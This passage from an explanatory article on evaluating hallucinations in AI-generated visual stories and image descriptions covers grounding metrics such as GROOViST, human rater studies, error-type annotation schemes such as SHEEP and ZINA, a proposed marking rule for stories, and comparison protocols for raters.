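The order of the photographs is some evidence of what happened first, but it does not show why anything happened. "The fire died down, so everyone went home" and "Everyone went home, and the fire died down" both fit photograph 5. A story could also attribute the laugh in photograph 3 to the dog having just stolen a hot dog. The dog doesn't appear until photograph 4, but it could have been there all evening.

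Film stills raise the same problem. The Visual Writing Prompts dataset contains 13,213 sequences of five to ten film frames, chosen so that the same characters recur, with stories by crowd workers. *On the Challenges in Evaluating Visually Grounded Stories* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2025) includes a human story and several model stories for one of these sequences. In both the human story and Qwen2.5-VL's, a woman finds her friend upset in a bedroom, and there is money in the friend's bag. In the human story, the friend is crying because she finally got a job, and the money is an advance on her pay. In Qwen2.5-VL's story, the friend has discovered a betrayal, and the money belongs to someone else.

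The two explanations are nearly opposite, yet both fit a woman in tears and a bag of money. A rater who saw only one story would have little reason to question it. A rater who saw both side by side could easily tell that at least one writer was guessing, but not which one.

In *StoryMovie*, Oliveira and de Matos (2026) matched film stills with the films' scripts and subtitles, which make it possible to check what happened. They point out that a model may identify two people correctly in every image and still describe family members as a couple, or give a line of dialogue to the wrong person. They argue that the pictures cannot reveal such errors. That is a little too strong, since a wedding dress or a school uniform is some evidence of a relationship, but often the pictures contain no such evidence.

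For each of 38 scenes, GPT-5 wrote three multiple-choice questions based on the script, one each about an emotion, an action and a relationship. It then tried to answer them using only a model's story about the scene. With Qwen Storyteller's stories, it answered 68.4% of the action questions correctly, but only 55.3% of the relationship questions. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

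Oliveira and de Matos then trained a new version on stories that drew on the scripts. With its stories, the figure for relationships rose to 94.7%. A model seems unlikely to learn that much about relationships from stills alone. The training and test stories were a random split of one collection, so scenes from the same film could be in both, and the model may have learned who was related to whom from other scenes. There are also only 38 questions of each type. The earlier model's low score is more useful here because it suggests that stories can follow the pictures and still get relationships wrong. Someone judging a story about photos of a stranger's barbecue has no script to check those relationships against.

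### Plots that explain away the evidence

The guitar in Story B is fairly easy to catch because nothing else depends on it. Suppose the story instead read: "The woman in the red jacket laughed at the men's singing. Then they put down their guitar to feed the dog." The guitar now explains why the woman was laughing, and the new sentence explains why there is no guitar in photograph 4, where the men are sitting beside the dog.

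That change makes the guitar an unverifiable detail instead of a contradicted one. The photographs support it no better than before, but a rater can no longer point to one that shows the sentence is false. Removing the guitar would also require rewriting two sentences, which may make a rater more reluctant to call it an error. Snowballing can produce this kind of plot without any intention to deceive.

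Ilinykh and colleagues suggest that fluent writing makes it hard for readers to notice the differences between human and model text. They also measured how predictable each story was to three language models, and the human stories were less predictable to all three. Readers may have fewer reasons to stop and check a story that unfolds as they expect. But the researchers did not test this on people, so the link between fluency and missed errors is only a plausible guess.

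### How GROOViST scores a story

An automatic score could in principle do some of this checking. In their 2024 study, Surikuchi and colleagues used one called GROOViST, which they had published the year before, to measure how closely a story matches its images. It works as follows:

1. Software picks out the story's noun phrases, such as "the fire pit" or "a dog".
2. CLIP, a model that measures how well words match images, compares each phrase with regions of all the images.
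3. GROOViST keeps only the best match for each phrase.
4. It subtracts the average score of all noun phrases in the dataset, so that a phrase with a poor match lowers the total.
5. It gives more weight to concrete words such as "steak" than to abstract ones such as "fun".
6. It adds up the results and divides by the number of noun phrases.

Written as a formula, the score for a story with *n* noun phrases is

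$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \left(\max_{b}\, s(p_i, b) - \theta\right)$$

where *p* is a noun phrase, *b* is any region of any image, *s* is the CLIP match between them, *θ* is the dataset average and *c* is the weight for concreteness. The paper gives the range as −1 to 1, but some of the scores it prints are above 1, so those scores have probably not gone through a final rescaling.

The third step can miss misplaced details. Suppose "The dog watched the hot dogs cook" was written for photograph 2, but "the dog" has a match of 0.30 with photograph 4 and only 0.12 with photograph 2, and the dataset average is 0.20. GROOViST keeps the 0.30, which is above the average, so the phrase raises the story's score. If the phrase were compared only with photograph 2, it would lower the score. GROOViST would also give the same score to "The dog ate the hot dogs", because it scores only the noun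 phrases.

Searching all the images makes sense because a story often refers to people or things from earlier pictures. Story A, for example, ends with everyone having gone home, and photograph 5 shows nobody. Comparing each sentence only with its own photograph would penalise this ordinary storytelling. But a score that allows these references also accepts details in the wrong place.

### Measuring the distance from human stories

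A high grounding score is not necessarily a good sign, because a story should go beyond the pictures to some extent. Surikuchi and colleagues therefore asked how close each model's story came to a human story about the same images. Along with grounding (*G*), they measured coherence (*C*), the average probability that each sentence follows from the ones before it, and repetition (*R*), where a higher score means less repeated wording. Their distance is the average of the three gaps between the human story (*H*) and the model story (*M*):

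$$d_{HM} = \frac{|C_H - C_M| + |G_H - G_M| + |R_H - R_M|}{3}$$

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the published scores for four of the stories about the VIST barbecue. TAPM is a small model built for visual storytelling, and LLaVA and BLIP-2 are general models.

| Writer | Coherence | Grounding | Repetition | Distance from human story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.968 | – |
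| TAPM | 0.992 | 0.597 | 0.938 | 0.122 |
| LLaVA | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.164 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.294 | 1.024 | 0.884 | 0.291 |

BLIP-2's story has the highest grounding score, above even the human story's, because it is a series of captions. Its poor coherence makes it the furthest from the human story overall. The dropped hot dog in LLaVA's story has little effect on that story's grounding score, because "a hot dog" and "the fire" match the photographs whether or not anyone dropped anything.

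The distance compares only amounts of grounding, not which details are right. If a person and a model each invented one object, their grounding scores could be almost equal, even if the person's invention was harmless and the model's contradicted a photograph.

Across the VIST test set, LLaVA had the smallest average distance from human stories, 0.16, followed by TAPM at 0.214. TAPM with a newer language model, Llama 2, did about as well as LLaVA. On these scores, the best models wrote stories much like people's.

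### What the raters preferred

Surikuchi and colleagues then checked whether people agreed. They took 100 stories by LLaVA and 100 by the upgraded TAPM, and paired each with a human story about the same photographs. Five volunteers who had no connection with the project looked at the photographs and both stories, and chose one of four answers:

- the first story is better
- the second story is better
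- both are similarly fine
- both are similarly bad

The raters' instructions allowed stories to be "creative/imaginative within reason". A better story might be more natural, more related to the images or more engaging. The raters had to decide for themselves what was within reason and how to weigh these qualities.

Human stories won 46% of the time against one model and 57% against the other, while LLaVA's stories won only 16.6% of the time and TAPM's only 6.2%. The 57% is probably for TAPM, because the paper states that human stories won more often against it, although the sentence gives the two numbers in the opposite order. If so, about 37% of the judgements for each model were ties. The percentages must refer to individual judgements, since 100 stories could not produce 16.6%.

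Raters clearly favoured the human stories, but their choices were also somewhat related to the distance. For TAPM, the average distance was 0.279 when raters preferred the human story and 0.243 when they judged the two stories similar, a statistically significant difference. For LLaVA, the averages were 0.240 and 0.226, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Afterwards, Surikuchi and colleagues asked the raters what had made a story better. Some reported using their own knowledge of the world to tell creative stories from hallucinated ones. Raters also disliked stories that described events without connecting them, and generally preferred stories that expressed emotion. The paper illustrates these remarks with three pairs of stories:

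| Photographs | Scores of the more literal story | Scores of the freer story | Raters' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween | grounding 1.661, coherence 0.980 | grounding 0.703, coherence 0.647 | Four of five chose the literal story or judged the freer one bad |
| Dinner with a cake | grounding 1.341, coherence 0.956 | grounding 0.815, coherence 0.504 | All five chose the freer story |
| Holiday party | grounding 1.576, coherence 0.996 | grounding 0.827, coherence 0.999 | All five chose the freer story |

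The literal Halloween story mentions people carving pumpkins, decorations around the house and lights inside the pumpkins. In the freer one, a pumpkin is angry because someone has stolen its seeds. It waits until dark, goes into the house and takes revenge, and nobody survives. Surikuchi and colleagues present this pair as an example of hallucination, but the four raters may not all have preferred the literal story. A rater who thought the angry pumpkin story was bad but did not want to choose the literal one could only answer that both were bad.

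The freer dinner story also contains many details that a photograph could not show. It describes the dinner as a married couple's first meal together and praises roses that someone had sent. All five raters preferred it. The freer story scored lower on grounding and coherence in both pairs, but the raters preferred it in only one, so the scores alone could not have predicted which invention they would accept.

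Plausibility may explain the difference. If raters use their knowledge of the world to judge details, they will be good at rejecting impossible events, such as a pumpkin taking revenge. The same knowledge won't help them with the steaks in Story B, because newlyweds could well have had that dinner. Three pairs are not enough to establish this, especially since they were chosen as illustrations.

Raters may also overlook whether a story's descriptions belong to the same event. On a poster about the study, Surikuchi and colleagues identify the freer holiday party story as human and the literal one as a model's. The human writer described a single office party at a hotel, where the younger and older workers sat at opposite ends of the table and everyone stayed until closing time. The model described each image separately, including a restaurant kitchen, a family having a quiet meal and a grand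 banquet hall. A rater who checked the model's descriptions one by one might accept them all without asking whether the people were at the same party.

The study measured overall preference, so it doesn't show how many false details the raters noticed. The raters also could not react normally to invented names, because VIST replaces names with placeholders such as "[female]" and raters were told to ignore these. Surikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small. The models are also old (TAPM dates from 2021 and this version of LLaVA from 2024), so the human advantage may be a different size with current models.

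### Newer models

In their 2025 follow-up, Surikuchi and colleagues used the same distance measure on Visual Writing Prompts and added newer models. Qwen2.5-VL came closest to the human stories, with a distance of 0.163, and the other four systems ranged from 0.200 to 0.238. Qwen2.5-VL's advantage was largest on grounding.

The researchers then read a random selection of the stories themselves. They found that the scores reflected overall quality but not changes in topic, character and emotion. For the bedroom sequence, one version of TAPM wrote about a woman looking for an earring and ended with people leaving for battle in helicopters. LLaVA wrote about a woman lost in a city who finds a hidden bookshop. Surikuchi and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear how to separate creative writing that fits the pictures from implausible hallucination. The follow-up supports their earlier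 point about the scores, but they did not repeat the study with raters, so it does not show whether people still preferred the human stories.

The comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues includes more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. They used 60 sequences from Visual Writing Prompts and combined five automatic measures into one score for narrative coherence. The measures covered how consistently a story returns to the same people and things, how varied the links between its parts are, how often the topic changes, how long characters remain in the story, and how well mentions of characters match the images. Human stories scored highest, at 0.50, while the models' scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. Human stories also had more causal links, while stories from most models relied more on the order of events.

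The order was different on GROOViST, which measures grounding. Human stories scored 0.45, while four of the five models scored from 0.56 to 0.75 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.35. Ilinykh and colleagues take this to mean that people go further beyond what is visible in the pictures than models do.

Grounding clearly no longer separates human stories from model stories in the way one might expect, though that comparison used no human raters, and a higher combined score does not prove that readers would enjoy a story more. A rater who judges two stories by counting the things that also appear in the photographs may prefer the one that reads more like a list of captions, even if some of those things are in the wrong sentence.

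## Writing the rules raters use to mark errors

Two raters can accept the same definition of hallucination and still mark a text differently. In Story B, one might highlight "steaks" and the other the whole sentence. In Story A, one might mark the name Anna as an error while the other does not. Written rules settle such cases before marking starts.

SHEEP, the dataset that Mickus and colleagues published in August 2026, is a good example to follow because they printed the full instructions they gave their annotators. They wrote those instructions for answers to questions about single images, so the instructions need some changes for stories.

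### The five labels in SHEEP

Annotators gave each stretch of text that they marked one of five labels.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The thing, property or event is not in the image at all | "an umbrella" when there is none |
| Mischaracterisation | The thing is in the image, but the text describes it wrongly | "bus" for a van |
| Misread text | The text misquotes writing that is visible in the image | "SHOP" for a sign that reads "STOP" |
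| Miscounting | The text gives the wrong number of visible things | "three people" for two |
| Other | No other label fits, and the annotator explains why in a comment | – |

Some errors could fall under two labels, so the instructions include tie-breaking rules. If the text quotes a sign that does not exist, the error is an invention, because there was nothing to misread. If a sign reads "50% OFF" and the text gives 30%, the error is misread text, even though it involves a number.

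Annotators also had to mark unrelated errors separately. If they found nothing wrong, they wrote "No hallucination" in a comment box. That last rule is worth copying because it distinguishes texts annotators checked from texts they skipped.

### Unverifiable claims and hedges

Annotators mark claims that the picture can't verify. In "This restaurant serves Mexican food", they mark "Mexican" if the picture shows no food or other clue. A claim about causes can pass if the evidence is visible. For example, "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable when the picture shows a termination notice and a man packing his office belongings into a box.

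Mickus and colleagues write in their paper that hedges, such as "it looks like" and "possibly", are not hallucinations, because models ought to express uncertainty. Under their instructions, however, annotators leave only the hedge itself unmarked and still judge the claim that follows it. So "It looks like they grilled steaks" would still contain an error if the claim about steaks were wrong.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), the report on the competition that used SHEEP, includes an example in which a model wrote that a smiley face on a protest banner was "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands". All three annotators marked "positive" despite the word "potentially". They also all marked "smiley", so the face was apparently not smiling. None of them marked the model's guess that the writing "might suggest a critical stance".

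The annotators seem to have accepted hedged guesses unless the picture contradicted them. That would be a clearer rule than asking whether the picture supports the claim, since a picture rarely gives full support to a guess. Under this rule, "It may have been around midnight" would pass for photograph 5. However, a model could avoid error marks by hedging everything, so raters should also be able to report that a text is too vague to be useful.

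### How well the raters agreed

SHEEP has 20,000 items, with 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three people marked nearly every item. Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 annotators per language, mostly university students, and one of the French annotators dropped out. Each annotator practised on throwaway items, attended a briefing and then marked about 1,250 answers over a month.

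The images were deliberately difficult. Some came with questions based on false premises, and others showed oddities such as three-legged cats. The results are therefore better evidence of how people apply the rules than of how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column covers only items in which all the annotators found an error.

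| Source of the answers | Is there an error? | Which type is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random model answers | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model answers preselected by a judge model | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 | 0.63 |

In the first column, 0.41 means that two annotators agreed about 70% of the time on whether a random answer contained any error, and 0.57 means they agreed nearly 80% of the time. At 0.41, they disagreed on roughly three answers in ten, even though they were trained and had detailed instructions.

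Agreement on the exact words was also modest. Mickus and colleagues divided the number of characters that both raters marked by the number that either marked. If one rater marks "steaks" and another marks "grilled steaks", the result is 6/14, or 0.43. The average for preselected answers was 0.42, and it fell to 0.31 when the labels also had to match.

Raters who mark different words may still have found the same error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, examined an earlier dataset in which several people had marked errors in text-only answers. In 22% of the pairs of annotators who had both marked something but not exactly the same words, one person's marks lay inside the other's.

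Belikova and Rykov propose a score that gives full credit to a narrower mark inside a wider one, but they show that marking a single character in each error earns a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the marked text. For human raters, it makes sense to count nested marks as agreement about the error and to check separately whether anyone is marking too much or too little.

Even with good rules, agreement between annotators can vary by language and by the model that wrote the text. All the annotators in SHEEP followed the same guidelines, but on model answers their agreement about whether an error existed ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, and from 0.30 for answers by Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for those by Gemma 3. Anyone adopting these rules should measure agreement on their own texts.

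### Invention or mischaracterisation?

Among the error types, raters most often confused invention with mischaracterisation. In principle, the choice depends on whether the thing exists in the image. Photograph 2 in Story B shows food, but the text gives the wrong kind, so "steaks" is a mischaracterisation. A rater could also reason that the photograph contains no steak and call it an invention.

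Actions are even harder to classify, because the instructions list "imagined actions" under invention and "wrong activity" under mischaracterisation. All three annotators called the grazing black sheep an invention, but the judge model had labelled the answer a mischaracterisation, and both labels fit the instructions. The same problem arises with the two men in Story B, who are sitting in photograph 4 and have no guitar.

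One remedy is to ask the rater for a correction. If the rater would replace the word with the right name for something visible, as with "hot dogs" for "steaks", the error is a mischaracterisation. If the rater would delete the word, the error is an invention. Actions need an extra rule because people in a photograph are always doing something, so a rater can nearly always replace one verb with another. A simple rule is to call the action an invention if it requires an object that is not in the photograph, such as a guitar.

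Merging the two labels may be easier. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a model describes things that are absent or misidentifies things that are present. It matters less to someone choosing between two stories, because the steaks and the guitar both contradict the photographs. That person would find it more useful to separate contradicted details from unverifiable ones, but SHEEP's labels do not separate them.

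### Where to get texts for raters to mark

For each language, Mickus and colleagues picked 2,300 model answers at random, chose another 2,300 with the help of a judge model, and added 400 answers that contained a deliberate mistake written by a person.

Randomly chosen answers best represent what a model produces, but they are inefficient for studying errors. An annotator who read one usually marked no errors, and rare error types such as miscounting hardly appeared.

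To find more of the rare error types, Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 label all the model answers. They took every answer labelled as misread text or miscounting and tried to balance the other types. Gemma 3 was unreliable, flagging many answers in which annotators found no error and missing many errors that they did find in the random answers. Preselection can help collect examples, but the resulting sample cannot be used to estimate how often a model makes errors.

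The human writers had to include one type of mistake in each answer and aim for equal numbers of the four main types. An annotator had to be able to find the mistake from the image without searching the web. The writers produced 400 answers across the four languages. Mickus and colleagues then machine-translated each answer into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand, for a total of 1,600 answers.

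Raters agreed most on answers with a planted error, but that probably overstates how well the rules work in practice. One deliberate, discoverable error is easier to mark than several vague ones in a real answer. Even so, raters sometimes marked nothing in an answer with a planted error.

Human-written errors are most useful for training raters, because the trainer knows what the writer intended. They can also help compare automatic checkers. Mickus and colleagues tested ten models as judges and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 between the judges' scores on human-written answers and their scores on model answers. Measuring a model's error rate, though, requires a random sample of its outputs.

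### Schemes with six and eight types

In *ZINA*, which also presents an automatic detector, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues sort errors into six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation and fact. The fact type covers named people and places. They started with five types from earlier work and, according to the supplement to *ZINA* (2025), added the number type after a pilot with 200 samples revealed frequent errors in numbers. The pilot also revealed many grammatical errors, which they told annotators to ignore.

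*Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses eight types of visual hallucination. Rani and colleagues published an earlier version of these types in 2024. The table applies all three schemes' definitions to sample errors.

| Error | SHEEP | *ZINA* | Rawte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guitar that is not there | Invention | Object | Contextual guessing |
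| Steaks instead of hot dogs | Mischaracterisation | Object | Visual illusion or "VLM as classifier" |
| A blue jacket instead of a red one | Mischaracterisation | Attribute | No clear type |
| The dog on the wrong side of the men | Mischaracterisation | Relation | No clear type |
| Three men instead of two | Miscounting | Number | Numeric discrepancy |
| A misread sign | Misread text | Text | Wrong reading |
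| One famous person mistaken for another | Mischaracterisation | Fact | Identity incongruity |
| A man described as a woman | Mischaracterisation | Object | Gender anomaly |
| A Canadian coast placed in France | Invention or mischaracterisation | Fact | Geographic erratum |

*ZINA* avoids the confusion between invention and mischaracterisation because its types depend on which part of the description is wrong, so the guitar and the steaks are both object errors. But it has no obvious type for a wrong action, such as "The dog ate the hot dogs" when the dog is only sitting. That is a serious gap for stories, where much of the meaning is in the verbs.

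Finer error types can show where a model needs work. When Wada and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, misread text made up 15.0% of the smaller model's errors and 8.6% of the larger one's, while object errors rose from 27.3% to 40.4%. These are shares of each model's errors, so the larger model did not necessarily make more object errors. A single hallucination rate would not have shown this shift in the mix of errors.

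The disadvantage is that some error types are rare. Wada and colleagues had 211 crowd workers mark errors in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models. Object and attribute errors made up 73% of the marked errors, and misread text only 3.2%. At that rate, a researcher would need about 3,100 marked errors to collect 100 examples of misread text.

More types also give raters more chances to disagree. Rawte and colleagues allowed only one type per sentence, and their annotators were confused when a sentence fitted two. Still, the four annotators' agreement was 0.82 on whether a caption contained a hallucination and 0.78 on its type, well above the figures for SHEEP. But these annotators were interns who worked together and settled the categories in discussion after marking 2,000 captions. They labelled whole sentences, which is easier than choosing exact words, and Rawte and colleagues left out rare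 errors that did not fit the scheme. The higher agreement therefore does not show that eight types are easier to apply than five.

Rawte and colleagues also assign a severity to each type, such as "alarming" for a wrong location and "low" for misread text. A fixed ranking is risky because the harm depends on the specific error and how someone will use the text. Misreading an allergy warning could be far worse than placing a beach in the wrong country. If severity matters, raters should judge it separately for each error.

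In *ZINA*, each marked error comes with a correction, and replacing the marked words with it should be enough to fix the text. This rule is worth adopting with any set of error types. In one example, the marked word is "books" and the correction is "containers and boxes". A correction shows another reader what the rater thought was wrong, even if the error type is debatable. The rule also keeps marks short. In the human annotations, object errors averaged 1.5 words and number errors averaged 1.2.

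### Why rules for descriptions fail for stories

The SHEEP instructions list "narrative details" among the things raters should mark if the image does not support them. This rule is reasonable for answers to factual questions, but it penalises stories for invented details, which are a normal part of storytelling.

Under these rules, a strict rater could mark "friends", "Anna", "an old joke", "for scraps" and "by midnight" in Story A. In Story B, the same rater would mark "friends", "steaks" and "played guitar", and perhaps the sentence about firewood. Story A would have five errors and Story B three or four, although only Story B contradicts the photographs.

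Oliveira and de Matos describe a different standard for stories. A storyteller may infer a character's thoughts or past experiences but should stay faithful to what is visible, so they should not describe a clearly crying person as happy. In work on text summaries, the FaithBench dataset similarly divides hallucinations into unwanted, benign and questionable ones, according to Belikova and Rykov. This lets a rater record that a detail is unsupported without treating it as a fault.

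### A proposed rule for stories

The following rule builds on those ideas. It is a proposal, and it still needs testing with raters.

1. Mark every detail that the photographs contradict, even if it improves the story.
2. Mark an invention if it changes who is present or what visibly happens.
3. Accept other inferences, such as names, thoughts, feelings, causes and times of day.

The first part also covers details that come from the wrong picture and contradict the photograph for that sentence, as well as a name the story gives to two people.

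Raters may find the second part easier to apply if they imagine a silent film of the whole evening. "Anna laughed at an old joke" passes because the film would show her laughing whatever the reason. "Anna laughed because the dog had stolen a hot dog" fails because the film would have to show a theft, and the photographs give no evidence of one. A quarrel between photographs 4 and 5 would be an error for the same reason. The film would also show everyone leaving, but mentioning this is not an error because the empty chairs are evidence for it.

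One objection is that the line between interpreting a photograph and adding to it remains subjective. "The dog waited for scraps" is an interpretation of a dog sitting still. "The dog begged for scraps" might describe the same dog, or it might add a raised paw that the photograph doesn't show. Two careful raters could disagree about "begged", and a longer rule would only move the disagreement to another word. Raters in SHEEP often disagreed under a simpler standard, which suggests that such disagreements would be common.

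The second part may also be too strict for some purposes. Stories often need events between the pictures, and a reader of fiction might welcome the stolen hot dog. But someone who wants a story about their own barbecue may object even to the name Anna, because they know the woman's real name. The instructions should therefore state who the story is for and give examples of what that reader would accept.

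A "questionable" label like the one in FaithBench would let raters record borderline cases without forcing a decision. Before the main study, several raters could mark the same small set of stories and discuss every difference. The difficult examples can then go into the instructions. To test the proposal, a researcher could give the same stories to two groups, one using the strict rules and the other using the proposed ones, and compare how well the raters in each group agree.

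### A separate test for irrelevance

Raters need a separate question about irrelevance because an irrelevant sentence may be true. Belikova and Rykov list two schemes for text-only models that already label irrelevance, FELM and DiaHalu, but both treat it as a type of hallucination. Marking irrelevance and hallucination separately makes it easier to see whether a model described the picture incorrectly or produced off-topic text.

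To decide whether a sentence is irrelevant, a rater can ask whether the reader would lose anything the task requires if it were removed. For the barbecue, the task is to tell one connected story with a sentence for each photograph. Removing "A woman in a red jacket laughed" would leave photograph 3 without a sentence. "Fire pits need dry wood to burn well" is irrelevant because the story would be just as complete without it.

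The rater should judge whether a detail is relevant separately from whether it is true. "They grilled steaks" is false, but it is the story's only sentence about the food, so it should be corrected rather than cut.

The test has two weaknesses. It flags repetition, because removing one of two similar sentences loses nothing, so raters should note repetition separately. It can also wrongly flag sentences that create a mood. "The night was warm and quiet" adds no event, but a reader who asked for a story may well want it. Raters should flag a sentence only if it adds neither information nor a mood that suits the task.

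### The rules applied to the two stories

The table compares the strict rules for descriptions with the proposed rules for stories. The first sentence is the same in both stories.

| Sentence | Words to mark under the strict rules | Result under the proposed rules | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: "Friends gathered round the fire pit." | "Friends", since they could be relatives | Acceptable inference | Yes |
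| A: "They roasted hot dogs." | None | No error | Yes |
| A: "Anna laughed at an old joke." | "Anna", "an old joke" | Two acceptable inferences | Yes |
| A: "The dog waited for scraps." | "for scraps" | Acceptable inference about what the dog wants | Yes |
| A: "By midnight everyone had gone home." | "By midnight" | Acceptable inference, and the empty chairs support the departure | Yes |
| B: "They grilled steaks." | "steaks" | Contradicted detail: change to "hot dogs" | Yes |
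| B: "A woman in a red jacket laughed." | None | No error | Yes |
| B: "Two men played guitar." | "played guitar" | Contradicted detail: change to "sat beside a dog" | Yes |
| B: "Fire pits need dry wood to burn well." | Possibly the whole sentence, as an outside fact | No contradiction | No |

Under the proposed rules, Story A has no errors, while Story B has two contradicted details and one irrelevant sentence.

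Neither set of rules covers omissions, because an omission leaves no words to highlight. Raters can list what is missing in a comment, as long as the instructions ask them to look through the photographs again after marking the text.

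## Setting up the comparison: pictures, pairs, questions and raters

After writing the marking rules, researchers must decide which photographs and texts to show raters, what to ask about them, and whom to recruit as raters. If the question is vague or the pairs are badly chosen, even thousands of votes may reveal little about false details.

### Comparing two texts or scoring each one

Cheng and colleagues gave up scoring each text alone from 1 to 5, although this is simpler than comparing two. Most of the long descriptions in their study covered the main content of the picture, so annotators struggled to choose an exact score, and their scores were inconsistent with one another.

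The closest test of this choice for factual errors used news summaries. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge four models' summaries of 200 articles, 100 from each of two collections. In one version, workers scored how well each summary matched the facts in the article, from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the most and least accurate of the four summaries, a method called best-worst scaling.

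The table shows two kinds of reliability. The first is how well workers agreed on single summaries, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The second is how closely the models' results in one half of the judgements matched those in the other half.

| Collection | Method | Agreement on single summaries | Match between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
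| CNN/DailyMail | Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| XSum | Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum | Best and worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Choosing the best and worst summaries was far more reliable than scoring them for CNN/DailyMail, where many summaries scored 4 or 5 and the scores barely separated them. Scoring worked about as well for XSum, where the summaries differed more in accuracy. So comparison seems to help most when the texts are close in quality, as texts from two good models often are.

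Scores also change over time, and people use scales differently. When Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to repeat their judgements a week later, their scores on a scale of 1 to 5 changed by an average of 0.92 points. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge the beauty of images, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Across annotators, the share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more alike when they compared pairs instead. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from the summaries, because judging beauty depends more on taste than noticing a missing guitar does. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that models acting as judges were also most reliable when comparing pairs.

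Tang and colleagues did not test plain side-by-side comparison, because comparing every text with every other becomes expensive. This matters little with only two systems, since each picture needs one comparison. But eight stories about the same photographs make 28 pairs, so scoring the eight stories instead may be a better use of a small budget.

A comparison can also hide errors that a score can reveal. If both stories about the barbecue contain false details, one of them still wins, so raters need some way to report errors in the winner.

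### One protocol in full

Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 comparisons between October 2024 and February 2025 to rank 14 models and a set of human writers on long descriptions of single images. The photographs came from DOCCI, a collection of high-resolution pictures of everyday scenes. Each already had a long description written by a person, and these were compared with the models' descriptions. To avoid depending on one prompt, the researchers wrote ten, such as "Describe this image in detail", and checked that all ten produced texts of similar quality and length.

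Their platform did not choose pairs of models evenly. It favoured the pairs for which one more vote would do most to reduce uncertainty:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here *a* is a pair of models, *n* is the number of votes on that pair so far, and *σ²* is the estimated variance of the results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with four votes is more than 100 times as likely to come up next as one with 100 votes. The aim was to collect more votes on closely matched models, whose order was still in doubt. This is useful for ranking 15 competitors, but someone comparing two systems can show raters every pair of outputs.

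The written guidelines told annotators to weigh several things in a single decision:

- **Precision:** colours, quantities, positions and postures should match the picture.
- **Informativeness:** the text should cover what matters, so "an otter" is better than "a small animal".
- **Hallucination:** annotators should heavily penalise objects that are clearly absent.
- **Length:** a longer text is not better in itself, and wordy or repetitive texts should lose credit.
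- **Ties:** annotators could declare a tie if they found it genuinely hard to choose.

To help them decide, raters could also imagine describing the picture to someone with impaired sight, or ask what picture each text would lead a reader to imagine. The second exercise is a good way to notice false details, because a rater who pictures a steak on the fire can then check the photograph for one.

All the annotators were graduate students in language processing, and four co-wrote the paper. They practised on 100 captions and discussed the guidelines in workshops before the main study. During the study, experts checked samples of each person's work, and the platform alerted the experts to anyone who was consistently faster than average. The platform also discarded any answer given in under five seconds. Comparisons took 142 seconds on average, for a total of about 257 hours of work.

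Cheng and colleagues had different annotators judge the same 400 randomly chosen pairs, and the annotators agreed 78.2% of the time. The paper also gives a lower figure, 68.3%, in a table that counts ties as a possible answer. This figure averages four groups of 100 pairs, sorted by how far apart the two competitors were in the final ranking. Agreement was 81% for the most unequal competitors and 62% for the closest. The two overall figures probably differ because they treat ties differently, though the paper does not explain the gap. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time.

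Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to annotators' different views about which parts of a picture matter, not to carelessness. This is plausible because the guidelines let each annotator decide how to weigh a missing detail against a false one.

GPT-4o matched or beat the human descriptions. Most open models were well behind, though the much smaller InternVL2-26B, also open, did surprisingly well. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

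### Choosing pictures and pairs

The pictures should resemble those the system will describe in use. Cheng and colleagues note that everyday photographs are a poor test of how models handle artworks or medical images. The pictures should also be new to the models. The DOCCI photographs were newer than the training data of most models in 2024, but current models may well have seen them. A private set of recent photographs avoids this problem.

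Random pictures give the fairest picture of ordinary performance, though they may contain few of the rarer errors, as Mickus and colleagues found with random model answers. It is therefore worth adding a separate set of difficult pictures. Cheng and colleagues describe four kinds that caused trouble even for strong models:

- A clock showed about 1:07, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the time as about 1:53.
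- A cat's paw in the foreground belonged to a second cat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it to the first.
- A car on a tow truck had its rear end in the air, and GPT-4o wrote that the front was raised.
- A row of painted tomato slices became "artistic shields" in a description by GPT-4o mini.

For stories, useful difficult cases would include sequences where two people look alike or an important object appears in only one photograph. Results from the difficult set should stay separate from those from the random set.

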